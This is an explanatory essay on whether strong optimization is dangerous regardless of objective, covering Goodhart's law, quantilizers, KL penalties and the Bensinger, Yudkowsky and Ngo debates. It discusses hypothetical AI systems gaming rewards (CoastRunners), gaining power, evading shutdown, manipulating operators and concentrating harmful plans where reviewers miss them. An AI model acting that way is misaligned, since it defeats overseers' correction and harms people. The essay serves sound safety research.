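# Whether strong optimization is dangerous in itself or only when its objective is flawed

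## Selection, proxies and the idea of optimizing mildly

Optimization means searching a set of options for one that scores well on some measure. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that search so well that they find options no person would have thought of, some of which may be terrible for the people who set the task. Researchers disagree about whether that danger comes from the reach of the search or from flaws in the measure, and about whether it helps to build systems that deliberately search less hard. Both disputes rest on a few ideas from statistics and decision theory, and an example of one ordinary choice can introduce most of them.

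Suppose a company wants to build a factory and has software that can produce a million candidate plans. The company's true objective, V, is a factory that makes money for decades, doesn't injure its workers and doesn't poison the river beside it. No program can compute V from a blueprint, so the software ranks the plans by a proxy, U, that it can compute, such as forecast output per dollar of building cost. For most plans U is a fair guide to V, since a factory that produces little for its cost is rarely a good one. But U leaves out harm to the river, and the forecast has errors.

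The software learned from the drawings of experienced engineers, and it produces each kind of plan about as often as they would. This spread of options is the base distribution. Most of the plans have middling scores, and the few with very high scores are the tail. A maximizer takes the plan with the highest score. Calling an objective accurate because the proxy agrees with V means little without saying on which options they agree. Forecast output, for example, could rank the ordinary plans almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the ten with the highest scores.

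### Counting selection in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure how far into the tail a choice reaches. If a share s of all possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the optimization strength is log₂(1/s) bits. Each further bit halves the share. The best of 1,000 random plans is at about the top thousandth of the base distribution, or about 10 bits. The best of a million is about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-billion plan is about 30.

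Blind sampling needs twice as many draws for each additional bit. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, which nobody would get from a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book, since a trillion tries is only 40 bits. Most real optimizers don't sample blindly. An engineer who picks the best of 1,000 versions for each of ten separate parts of a factory examines only 10,000 versions, yet the odds of drawing ten parts that good at random are about one in 10³⁰. So a system can reach very rare options without an astronomical amount of work.

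The number of bits always depends on a base distribution and a ranking. A layout that any engineer would quickly sketch has almost no bits relative to the engineers' drawings, but a great many relative to random lines on paper. The plan that U ranks highest out of a million has 20 bits as measured by U, but only one bit as measured by V if its real quality is average.

*How to measure optimisation power*, a later forum post, objects that Yudkowsky's measure in bits tracks how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. A plan could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human one and only slightly better. The definition also doesn't imply that a 30-bit plan is more dangerous than a 10-bit one, and whether danger does rise with the number of bits is disputed.

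### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation of how selection goes wrong is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he warned that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In its popular version, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. In a well-known one, a system trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled one spot to hit the same boost again and again, and never finished the race.

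*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The regressional form comes from noise. A plan can rank first because it is good or because its forecast errs in its favor, and the winner usually benefits from both, so its V falls short of its U. In the extremal form, very high scores come from a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a forecast fitted to ordinary factories is used to score one fifty times larger. The causal form appears when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, productive factories have big parking lots because they employ many people, but adding parking to a plan adds no output. The adversarial form needs another agent with its own goals, such as a contractor who learns how the company scores plans and pads bids to score well.

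Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail. It is also fairly benign. If V and the forecast error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any plan's lead in U reflects higher V. The top-scoring plan of a million will have a V about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 4.9 for the plan with the highest V. The company misses some of the available value, but it still gains by searching more plans.

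With extremal error, by contrast, a longer search for a plan can leave the company worse off than picking one at random. This can happen when the forecast is wrong about enormous factories and they fill the top of the ranking. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, describe recent attempts to determine mathematically when optimizing a proxy serves the intended goal and when it damages it.

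### Stopping short of the top

If the trouble lies in the tail, one response is mild optimization, which is any method that deliberately stops short of the highest-scoring option. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the aim with a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without going on to fill galaxies with pink cars or improve its score at the twentieth decimal place.

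Mild optimization is harder to specify than it looks. Suppose a system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so extra pink cars add nothing. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still outranks one with a 0.999 chance, and a maximizer will go to great lengths to close that gap. A cruder rule is satisficing, which accepts any plan above a threshold, such as a 0.95 chance of a pink car. This rule allows mild plans, but it also allows a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, however extreme. And because a satisficer has no reason to stay one, as Arbital points out, it could hand the job to a newly built maximizer, which would easily clear the threshold.

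Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful rule in 2015. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, presents it as a formal version of satisficing. Taylor's system, the quantilizer, sorts the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution. With q = 0.01 and a million factory plans, it keeps the 10,000 plans with the highest scores and picks one. That is at least 6.6 bits of selection, against about 20 for the maximizer. At q = 1 the system imitates the engineers, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among plans the engineers might have drawn.

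The random draw matters more than the threshold. A satisficer may pick the strangest plan above the threshold every time. A quantilizer picks that plan only in proportion to its share of the kept plans, so plans that the engineers would almost never draw, which hopefully include building a maximizer to do the job, remain unlikely.

### The guarantee and its proof

Write p(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An option below the cutoff gets Q(a) = 0. An option above it gets Q(a) = p(a)/q, because the quantilizer discards everything else and scales up the remainder until the probabilities sum to one. A single option may straddle the cutoff, and it receives whatever probability is left over. The options from the cutoff upward have a total base probability of at least q, so this leftover can't exceed p(a)/q either.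 For every option, then:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

No option becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base distribution. Now let c(a) be the harm that option a would do, a number that is zero or positive. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

and the last sum is the expected harm from the base distribution. So the quantilizer does at most 1/q times as much harm, on average, as the engineers would.

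If q = 0.01 and one in 100,000 of the engineers' plans would poison the river, the quantilizer poisons it with a probability of at most 100 × 1/100,000, or one in 1,000. Counting plans gives the same answer. The million candidates include about ten poisonous ones. At worst, all ten rank among the top 10,000 on the proxy, and a random draw from those picks one of the ten with a probability of 10/10,000. A maximizer using the same ranking always picks the top plan, which could be poisonous. The guarantee weakens as q falls. At q = 0.00001 the quantilizer keeps only ten plans, all of which could be poisonous, so the upper bound on the probability is 1.

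The bound does not depend on how good the proxy is. The proof uses U only to decide which options to keep, and any other way of deciding would give the same bound. The limit of one in 1,000 would hold even if the score rewarded poisoning the river. This is deliberate, since Taylor derived the rule for the case where the proxy may be wrong in unknown ways.

The quality of the proxy determines how much good the quantilizer does and whether the real harm comes near the bound. If the poisonous plans score no better than the rest, they are as rare in the top 1% as they are overall, and the quantilizer is as safe as the engineers. Carey similarly observes in *when to use quantilization* that if the base distribution contains no hidden losses, a system may as well maximize, as long as it stays among the options the distribution covers.

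The guarantee has three practical limits. The base distribution must already be safe, because the bound caps a quantilizer's harm at a multiple of the base distribution's harm. The proof also bounds harm without accounting for benefits. If ordinary plans carry large risks offset by equally large benefits, a quantilizer could multiply the risks by 100 without multiplying the benefits. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in such cases and in repeated games.

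Repetition is a problem because the cap applies to each decision separately. Suppose the company quantilizes the choice of a solvent tank and then the choice of a drainage system, with q = 0.01 each time. A given pair of choices can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times likelier than if the engineers had chosen. If the river is harmed only when a certain tank is combined with a certain drain, the risk of harm can rise by that same factor of 10,000. The company can restore the factor of 100 by quantilizing the whole design as a single choice. But a system that acts thousands of times a day would have to treat its entire course of action as one choice, which leaves far less selection for each step.

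### Limiting an average instead

Developers of language models have mostly held optimization back by other means. They start from a model that predicts human text, train it further to earn a high score from a proxy for human approval, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, described every leading language model of that time as a product of this method. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for a system with probabilities π(a) and a base distribution p(a) is

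KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a))

To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier the system has made each option, then average over the options the system actually picks. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. A quantilizer makes every option it can pick 1/q times likelier, so its divergence is log₂(1/q), which is 6.6 bits at q = 0.01.

Training with a KL penalty means maximizing the average of U minus β times the divergence, where β sets how much drift costs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give this as the standard form. The best policy under such a penalty has a neat shape, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Add the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to π(a) and set the result to zero. The natural logarithm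 of π(a)/p(a) must then equal U(a)/β plus a constant, so that

π(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(U(a)/β)

Every option stays possible, and its probability grows exponentially with its score. If one plan scores 10β more than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A quantilizer caps each option separately, so with q = 0.01 it would never make any plan more than 100 times as likely as before. The exponential rule has no such fixed cap, because its penalty limits only an average over all the system's behavior.

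If the software behaves just like the engineers 99 times in 100 and picks one of the ten poisonous plans the remaining time, those plans become about 1,000 times likelier. Yet the divergence is less than a tenth of a bit, because nearly all of the software's behavior is unchanged. If the software were allowed the same 6.6 bits that the quantilizer uses, it could choose a poisonous plan 46% of the time, compared with at most 0.1% for the quantilizer.

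These are worst cases, and a KL penalty can be much stricter when the bad option is rare enough. Kwa and colleagues note that if an option has base probability p, taking it a small fraction α of the time adds roughly α log(α/p) to the divergence, which grows only logarithmically as the option gets rarer. They searched for text that would get the highest possible rating from a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. The best string they found was very improbable under the starting language model, at around 1,900 bits. Producing it 1% of the time would have added about 19 bits of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, too small a gain for a sensible optimizer to accept that much divergence.

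Cohen and colleagues write that a KL limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely to start with. This is true when an outcome's initial improbability is hundreds or thousands of bits, as it can easily be for a long string of text, but not when it is only about 17 bits, as for a one-in-100,000 event.

Their larger worry is about the base distribution. Both kinds of limit measure how far a system has moved from its starting point, which in practice is a learned prediction of what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because it can't rule them out. A system that copies the predictor exactly then has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people. A quantilizer has the same weakness. If the engineers would never poison the river but the software's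 model of them includes this in one of every 100,000 plans, the guarantee limits the chance of poisoning to a multiple of the model's rate, not of the engineers' rate of zero.

On the strength view, searching far into the tail is dangerous whatever the objective. Cohen and colleagues come close to this view when they report that extremely successful reward maximization may itself be a sign of bad outcomes for humanity.

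On the proxy view, strong search is dangerous only through errors in the objective. If U agreed with V on every plan the search could reach, the highest-scoring plan would also be the best one for the company, and choosing it would be safe. Which view is right affects whether mild optimization can be useful. If rarity itself is the danger, a safe system has to give up reach permanently, but a better proxy can recover some of it if the danger is proxy error.

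## The view that reaching rare outcomes is dangerous whatever the objective

Rob Bensinger gave one of the plainest statements of the strength view in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He argues that the danger of AI that can do science and engineering at a human level or above lies in "plans", his word for any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is very hard to reach. He counts thoughts and written text as actions too. People often attribute the danger instead to the system being an agent with its own goals or becoming self-aware, which Bensinger calls a misconception.

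### A plan drawn at random

Bensinger supports this view with a thought experiment. Someone draws a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to come up. They know only that carrying out the plan would achieve some technological feat well beyond human ability. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a human brain on a computer at high speed. If someone then pressed a button to carry out the plan, Bensinger expects that it would kill everyone, with very high probability.

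He gives three reasons. The feat is so hard that a plan which achieves it will usually involve acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to work if it includes gathering resources and removing threats. Finally, people are both a resource and a threat. A plan could put human bodies, and the food, water and air that keep them alive, to another use, and people might get in the way, for instance by building a rival AI that follows a different plan.

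On this view, the danger doesn't require malice, or even a planner. Bensinger grants that some plans for very hard goals are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are dangerous. He thinks this sounds strange only because nearly every clever plan people have encountered came from humans, who share most of their values and ways of thinking with one another.

The base distribution in this thought experiment includes much stranger plans than the one a quantilizer uses. The engineers in the factory example would never draw up a plan that keeps the plant running by seizing the national power grid, so a search through their drawings is very unlikely to find one. Nothing similar protects a search through every plan that could be written. Bensinger therefore also has to claim that AI systems are on course to produce plans more like random ones than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans.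 He grants that neither comparison describes machine learning very well.

### Yudkowsky on search and plans

Yudkowsky had already defended a similar position in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo from September 2021. When Ngo asked what it means to search over plans, Yudkowsky replied that, in some sense, "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once the search is strong enough, and that the details of the planning process matter less. He asked readers not to treat any single remark in the debate as his main argument.

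He said he had come to see this while writing an unpublished story about time travel. In the story, only self-consistent histories can happen, so events in the time loop have to lead back to its beginning. The people who built the time machine die because they would otherwise have prevented the trip or closed the loop too soon. Nobody in the story wants them dead, and the consistency requirement that leads to their deaths contains no goal.

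Yudkowsky later asked people to picture a paperclip-maximizing AI in the same way, as a broken time machine that outputs whatever leads to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that was a fact about the world before anyone built the AI.

Ngo kept looking for a way to get the plans without the danger, and asked about a system that only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that having people read the design first changes little, since a person can retype a dangerous DNA sequence into an email to the laboratory. Ngo then proposed a system that plans only for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could make it dangerous by describing the real world to it as the imaginary situation. Ngo also asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on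 the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its thought on killing its operators is lethal.

Yudkowsky also offered a plan that is safe, a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. It is both safe and useless because finding it took no work. To invent a plan that succeeds where people have failed, a system has to understand many complicated facts and steer through them, which he said is very dangerous "if it wasn't navigating exactly where you hoped".

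That last condition considerably weakens the strength view. It implies that a search that went exactly where people hoped would not be dangerous, however far it went, which is close to the proxy view. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the debate, made a similar concession in his notes. He wrote that a plan able to force history into a narrow band of outcomes is frightening whatever produced it, but he also attributed the worry to the fact that such a plan could aim at anything.

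People who argue that reaching rare outcomes is dangerous whatever the objective often conflate three arguments, each of which could be right even if the others are wrong. The first is that effective plans contain steps that gain power. The second is that people can't learn much about rare options from experience with ordinary ones. The third is that very rare samples may come from unusual sources.

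### Steps that gain power

The claim about power is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky's reference page *Instrumental convergence* defines as the observation that very different goals can lead to very similar strategies. His example is a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. An astronomer who found it would recognize it as the work of an advanced civilization without knowing what it was for, because such a machine would be useful for so many purposes.

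In the debate with Ngo, Soares explained why strong plans should have this property. Suppose a plan for founding a technology company brings its owner wealth and fame almost every time anyone tries it. Such a plan can't be a fixed list of steps, because competitors and markets change. It must include ways to notice obstacles and get around them, perhaps even superhumanly good methods for finding a rival's psychological weak points. He compared such a plan to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and redirects itself when it meets a mirror. Attempts to switch the system off or give it a new goal would be further obstacles, and the same abilities would get the plan around them too, unless someone had found a way to make an exception for such attempts.

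Bensinger makes the stronger claim that dangerous plans outnumber harmless ones among the plans that work. This does not follow from the usefulness of power alone. Under his weighting, each extra bit in a plan's description halves its chance of coming up. Suppose a quiet plan for brain emulation works 1% of the time, while a version that also seizes the world's power plants works 99% of the time but takes 50 more bits to describe. Seizing the plants makes success 99 times as likely, which offsets fewer than 7 of the 50 extra bits, so the quiet plan would still turn up far more often among the successes.

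The harmless plan could also be the one that needs 50 more bits. The shortest instruction may be to take resources wherever they are, and a harmless plan would have to add a list of everything to leave alone. Bensinger's argument works only if this is usually true for very hard goals. It may well be, since a plan that takes care of people has to contain some description of what they need. But he doesn't estimate the relative numbers of harmful and harmless plans, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

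How a system chooses among plans matters as much as how common those plans are. If seizing the power plants has a 99% chance of success and the alternative has 1%, a system that ranks plans by their chance of success will choose to seize them, however long that plan is. A system that accepts the first adequate plan it finds may never reach that one, even though the same plans are available to it.

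Alex Turner, who did his doctoral research on where instrumental convergence comes from, makes this objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He is responding to people who describe instrumental convergence as a fact about the space of possible plans and think this spares them from theorizing about AI minds. Turner argues that they can't predict a bad outcome without taking a stance on how AI systems will tend to select plans. He uses "psychology" broadly, and agreed with a reader who took him to mean simply that the processes inside a system affect whether instrumental convergence occurs. He does not argue that advanced AI is safe or that it will avoid dangerous plans.

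*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) uses a fictional case to argue that a system can be dangerous without wanting anything. The system is a text predictor with no memory between questions. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would ask the predictor for a list of ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each one, and then run all the code. The user declines to run the program, but if they had, the many copies of the system might have begun to coordinate and improve their own programs, until they made up a powerful agent pursuing paperclips. Veedrac's explanation is that the predictor had learned to give good answers, and building an agent is a very good answer to the question.

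Veedrac's story is an illustration, not an experiment. One critic complained in a comment on it that people hold intuitive metaphors about goal-seeking with great confidence and never examine them. The story also contains a proxy error, because the user wanted paperclips without a runaway swarm of programs but asked only for paperclips. If the predictor had scored its answers by everything the user cared about, the program would have ranked far below the online shop.

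### What ordinary plans can show about rare ones

The argument from thin evidence concerns what anyone could know about powerful plans beforehand, and it requires no assumption about what those plans contain. Bensinger touches on it when he says that people are optimistic about plans because they have dealt with weak plans, or with plans that human brains produced.

As selection gets stronger, testing a random sample of plans quickly becomes inadequate evidence of safety. Suppose the factory company studies 1,000 randomly chosen plans in full, including their effects on the river, and finds no harmful ones. If a fraction r of plans were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/1,000, so the company can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of plans are harmful. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% can multiply that rate by at most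 100, which gives an upper bound of 30%. With 30 bits of selection, the multiplier is about a billion, so the bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. To show by sampling alone that the risk is below 1% at that strength, the company would have to examine about 300 billion ordinary plans without finding a harmful one.

The company also could not rely on luck to find the rare plans, because the chance that its sample includes even one plan from the top billionth is about one in a million.

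Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, consider AI systems that could carry out years-long scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In such a project the search space is enormous, very few sequences of actions succeed, and the obstacles are new. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult integrals by random sampling, because existing techniques were inadequate. An AI doing similar work would have to learn facts and skills that its training never covered, so its behavior during training would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

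This argument gives a reason for caution but does not estimate the danger. The top billionth of plans could consist entirely of excellent factories. The argument also assumes that the only evidence comes from observing ordinary plans. If someone could independently confirm that the score still tracks the true objective among the highest-scoring plans, finding no problems in a sample of ordinary ones would hardly matter.

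### Where very rare samples come from

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that a more powerful quantilizer is more dangerous. He first asks where a trustworthy base distribution could come from. A natural approach is to train a model on human writing and prompt it to continue a text in which a good person explains how they would do some task. A single sample from this model is roughly the plan of a random good person. Jermyn says such a system is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

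The model's operators can get better output by drawing many samples and keeping the best. The best of a large number might read like the work of an unusually able biologist, or of a biologist on the best day of their career. But if it reads like the work of a biologist more capable than any who has ever lived, Jermyn warns, it could be the output of something else, such as the model's imitation of a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant and kindly biologist.

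An example with invented numbers shows how selection can make such a source dominate. Suppose one sample in ten million imitates a deceptive AI, and these samples always score extremely well. If the operators accept any plan as good as the top 1% of human-style samples, about one accepted plan in 100,000 comes from the deceptive source. If they demand a quality that only one human-style sample in a billion reaches, the imitations outnumber the human-style plans among those accepted by 100 to 1. The base distribution is the same in both cases, but the selection has increased from under 7 bits to about 23.

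Jermyn also doubts that quantilizing is worth the compute needed to draw so many samples. He expects developers to get more from using that compute on a larger model or a longer training run.

Commenters on his post disputed what a fair comparison would be. One wrote that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other kinds of optimizer when the training text is safe and the task doesn't need heavy filtering, and that they were never supposed to make text-imitating models safer. The commenter also thought an unsafe base distribution is a bigger problem than the loss of safety from filtering.

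Another commenter suggested feeding the model's better outputs back into its training so that the quality of its biology would gradually rise. Jermyn thought this better than asking directly for superhuman work, but it did not reassure him much, since a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous system without any noticeable jump.

According to a third comment, the quantilizer's guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. The proof actually needs only a finite average harm under the base distribution, but the practical point holds, because one sufficiently terrible option can dominate that average even if it is too rare to turn up in a lifetime of sampling.

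Jermyn's argument also depends on how plans are scored. The imitation of a deceptive AI ranks highest because its plan looks good to whatever does the scoring. If the score reflected the results of carrying out each plan, a ruinous plan would rank near the bottom, and further selection would make it less likely. The same applies to Jermyn's milder case, in which the model plays a well-meaning biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics more likely, a harm that the score left out.

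### Whether AI systems draw plans at random

Much of the resistance to Bensinger's argument concerns the word "random". In the comments on Bensinger's post, the AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that any training process, including a human childhood, can be described as random sampling from some distribution. Nothing about danger follows from that description until someone specifies the distribution and shows how it differs from the one behind human plans. Pope saw no reason to think that weighting plans by their length in a formal language describes how neural networks learn, or that it describes them better than it describes people.

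A commenter, dxu, replied, "Isn't it enough that they do differ?" On this view, nobody has to characterize the difference precisely, because an arbitrary way of generating plans is unlikely to produce the sort that humans would. Pope answered that people's brains also differ, and that even split-brain patients, whose main connection between the hemispheres no longer works, do not develop alien values. He added that training on human data gives networks at least some human-like tendencies.

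Another participant proposed restating the argument without randomness. In this version, human plans come from a distribution with many peculiar features that result from human biology and culture. Large neural networks lack those features, so their plans will differ from any person's plans much more than two people's plans differ from each other, and instrumental convergence makes a difference of that size dangerous. This version is better because it specifies how the distributions are supposed to differ, so critics have a definite claim to dispute.

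Jacob Cannell did deny it, describing language models as distillations of human thought that learn the same internal concepts as the brain's language areas and pick up human biases. Bensinger had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a system doesn't need to be human to predict humans, just as it doesn't need to be a cloud to predict clouds. A commenter made a similar point to Cannell, saying that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same text with the same aim, and nobody would conclude that it thinks like a person. Showing that the models think as people do would require comparing their internal concepts with human ones.

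Cannell ended with a more modest position than he started with. He agreed that thinking like a human doesn't guarantee good behavior, since humans are often in conflict with one another. But he thought developers could influence a model's values a great deal by choosing its training text.

If Pope and Cannell are right, an AI system's typical plans may be reasonably safe to draw from, which would help quantilizers and other methods that stay near the base distribution. It would help less with strong selection. A system could produce human-like plans 999,999 times in a million, and the top billionth of its plans could still be full of ones no human would write. The arguments about thin evidence and unusual sources would then apply in full, even though the original picture of a random draw would be wrong about nearly everything the system does.

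### Thirty bits and forty bits

The claim that reaching rare outcomes is dangerous whatever the objective faces a harder problem, even if Bensinger is right about almost every plan. Suppose that one plan in a billion achieves some difficult feat, and that only one in a thousand of those plans leaves people unharmed. A system that selects for success alone needs log₂(10⁹), or about 30, bits of optimization, and the plan it finds will harm people 999 times out of 1,000.

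Harmless successes make up one plan in a trillion, so a system needs log₂(10¹²), or about 40, bits of selection to find one. Measured against the same base distribution, this system reaches much further into the tail than the first, and blind sampling would need a thousand times as many draws. Yet the probability of harm falls from 99.9% to zero, because the objective counts the harm and the additional selection removes harmful plans.

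Weaker selection does not make a successful plan less likely to harm people. Suppose a system applies only 20 bits of selection, by drawing at random from the top millionth of plans, and every successful plan is in that group. One draw in a thousand will succeed, and 999 of every 1,000 successes will still harm people, so the chance of drawing a harmless success is one in a million. Whether the other draws are safe depends on what failed plans do, which the example does not specify.

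So the danger can't depend only on the number of bits. Someone who holds the strength view could answer that a machine able to find the one-in-a-trillion plan is dangerous even if its output is harmless. Yudkowsky makes this point about the planner for imaginary situations, which a small change would make dangerous. He has also said that a program that has learned to drive red cars will be able to drive blue ones. But the harm in this reply comes from what the machine would do with a different objective or question. That is a good reason to guard the machine closely, though it doesn't make the 40-bit plan any more harmful.

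The example is compatible with Bensinger's own statement that people need machinery that draws from a much narrower set of plans that are powerful enough to do the job but much less dangerous than powerful plans in general. The extra ten bits measure how much narrower that set is.

### Writing or checking the objective

A better reply from defenders of the strength view is that nobody knows how to specify those ten bits. The example assumes an objective that separates harmless successes from harmful ones. For plans beyond human ability, someone would have to write down that objective or train a system to have it, and then check that it works.

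Simple prohibitions fail when a capable system searches for ways around them. Gillen and Barnett give the example of a rule against saying anything false, which a system can satisfy while misleading people through what it leaves out. A ban on recognizable ways of killing people would do little to stop a determined murderer. Rules about outcomes, such as a rule against leaving a listener with less accurate beliefs, hold up better but are harder to define and measure. Gillen and Barnett trace the danger to goals and constraints that differ from what people intended, so their defense of the pessimistic conclusion is an argument about flawed objectives.

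Bensinger points out that developers can't supply real examples of an AI killing people to train against, so they have to use indirect substitutes. They also can't look inside a system that is designing nanotechnology and confirm that it is pursuing the goal they intended. Relying on human approval doesn't solve these problems. As Yudkowsky told Ngo, a system that selects plans for the approval they will get is still searching for a path to an outcome, which is people pressing "approve".

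The 40-bit example also shows how accurate a reviewer would have to be. If only one of 1,000 successful plans is harmless, a reviewer who always passes that one and catches 99% of the others will still let through about ten harmful plans, so roughly ten of the eleven plans that pass are harmful. For 99% of the plans that pass to be harmless, the reviewer could miss only about one harmful plan in 100,000. This calculation also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are random. If the system has learned what the reviewer tends to overlook, its harmful plans will be concentrated among the kinds the reviewer misses.

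This reply is persuasive for the hardest plans, but it changes the strength view. Reaching rare outcomes is now dangerous because the objective will probably be wrong in the places a strong search reaches, not whatever the objective is, and how wrong it is will depend on the task. Yudkowsky himself treated the search for machine-checkable proofs as a more hopeful case. He also presents the problem as a lack of knowledge and time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that he isn't claiming any of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to solve in a hundred years. He thinks the lethal difficulty is having to get the first critical attempt right without the simple, reliable methods that a century of work might produce.

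## The view that strong selection is safe when the objective is accurate

If a strong search is dangerous because its objective is wrong in the places it reaches, a search with a correct objective should be safe at any strength. If U equals V for every factory plan the software could produce, searching more plans can't make the result worse, because the software replaces its best plan only when it finds one with a higher V. Shrinking q can't lower a quantilizer's average V either, because dropping the lowest-scoring plans from a group never lowers the group's average.

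Now suppose U and V differ. The true value of a plan is its score minus the amount by which the score overrates it:

V(a) = U(a) − (U(a) − V(a))

Harder selection raises the score U(a), so the true value V(a) can fall only if the overrating, U(a) − V(a), grows faster than the score does. Any harm must therefore come from the overrating, and the number of bits of selection matters only because it affects how large the overrating becomes.

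### Russell on misspecified objectives

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) how a small omission from an objective can have large effects. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values. The factory score leaves out the river, so if treating a ton of waste costs a dollar and dumping it costs nothing, the highest-scoring plan dumps every ton.

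Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that catastrophe needs only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. In the usual practice in AI, which he calls the "standard model", people define a fixed objective and the machine does the rest. He considers this model a mistake for machines that act in the real world but keeps it as a special case for tasks where people can state everything relevant. Games are an example, since the rules of Go define winning exactly.

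Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behavior. He thinks this uncertainty is crucial to making AI systems "of arbitrary intelligence" provably beneficial. His proposal does not limit how strongly these systems search, so someone who thought arbitrary intelligence was dangerous under any objective could not accept it.

### A noisy score

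No real score matches V exactly, so the proxy view would be of little use if it couldn't tolerate some error. The simplest test is random noise, the source of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Measure U and V in standard deviations from the average plan, and suppose both follow a normal distribution with correlation r. Then

V = rU + √(1 − r²) × W

where W is noise that has nothing to do with U. The noise averages zero at every score, so plans with a score of u have an average true value of r × u. The table gives the result for a plan exactly at each cutoff.

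| Rarity of the score | Score U | Average V if r = 0.9 | Average V if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand (10 bits) | 3.09 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| One in a million (20 bits) | 4.75 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| One in a billion (30 bits) | 6.00 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the score overrates the one-in-a-million plan by about 2.4 standard deviations. The plan is still 2.4 standard deviations better than average, and the chance that it is worse than average is only about 0.3%, compared with 50% for a random plan. More selection helps in this way whenever the correlation is positive.

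This result depends on the relation between U and V staying linear all the way into the tail. Heavy-tailed error is one thing that can break this linearity.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this kind of overrating the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. In their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst compares three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects, on average, to gain 0.85 from an option worth zero.

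The analyst has also lost nothing, because the other two options were worth zero as well. The curse leads to disappointment, meaning that the result falls short of the forecast. The analyst would be harmed only if the result were worse than choosing at random or leaving things alone.

The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, since the best option then tends to rank first because of its true value, not an error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some faulty simulation results in the paper and found that this pattern still held.

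They recommend adjusting each estimate toward what was plausible before the analysis, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. If every estimate is equally reliable, this changes the forecast but not which plan is chosen. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the company would expect 4.3 from the top plan instead of 4.75.

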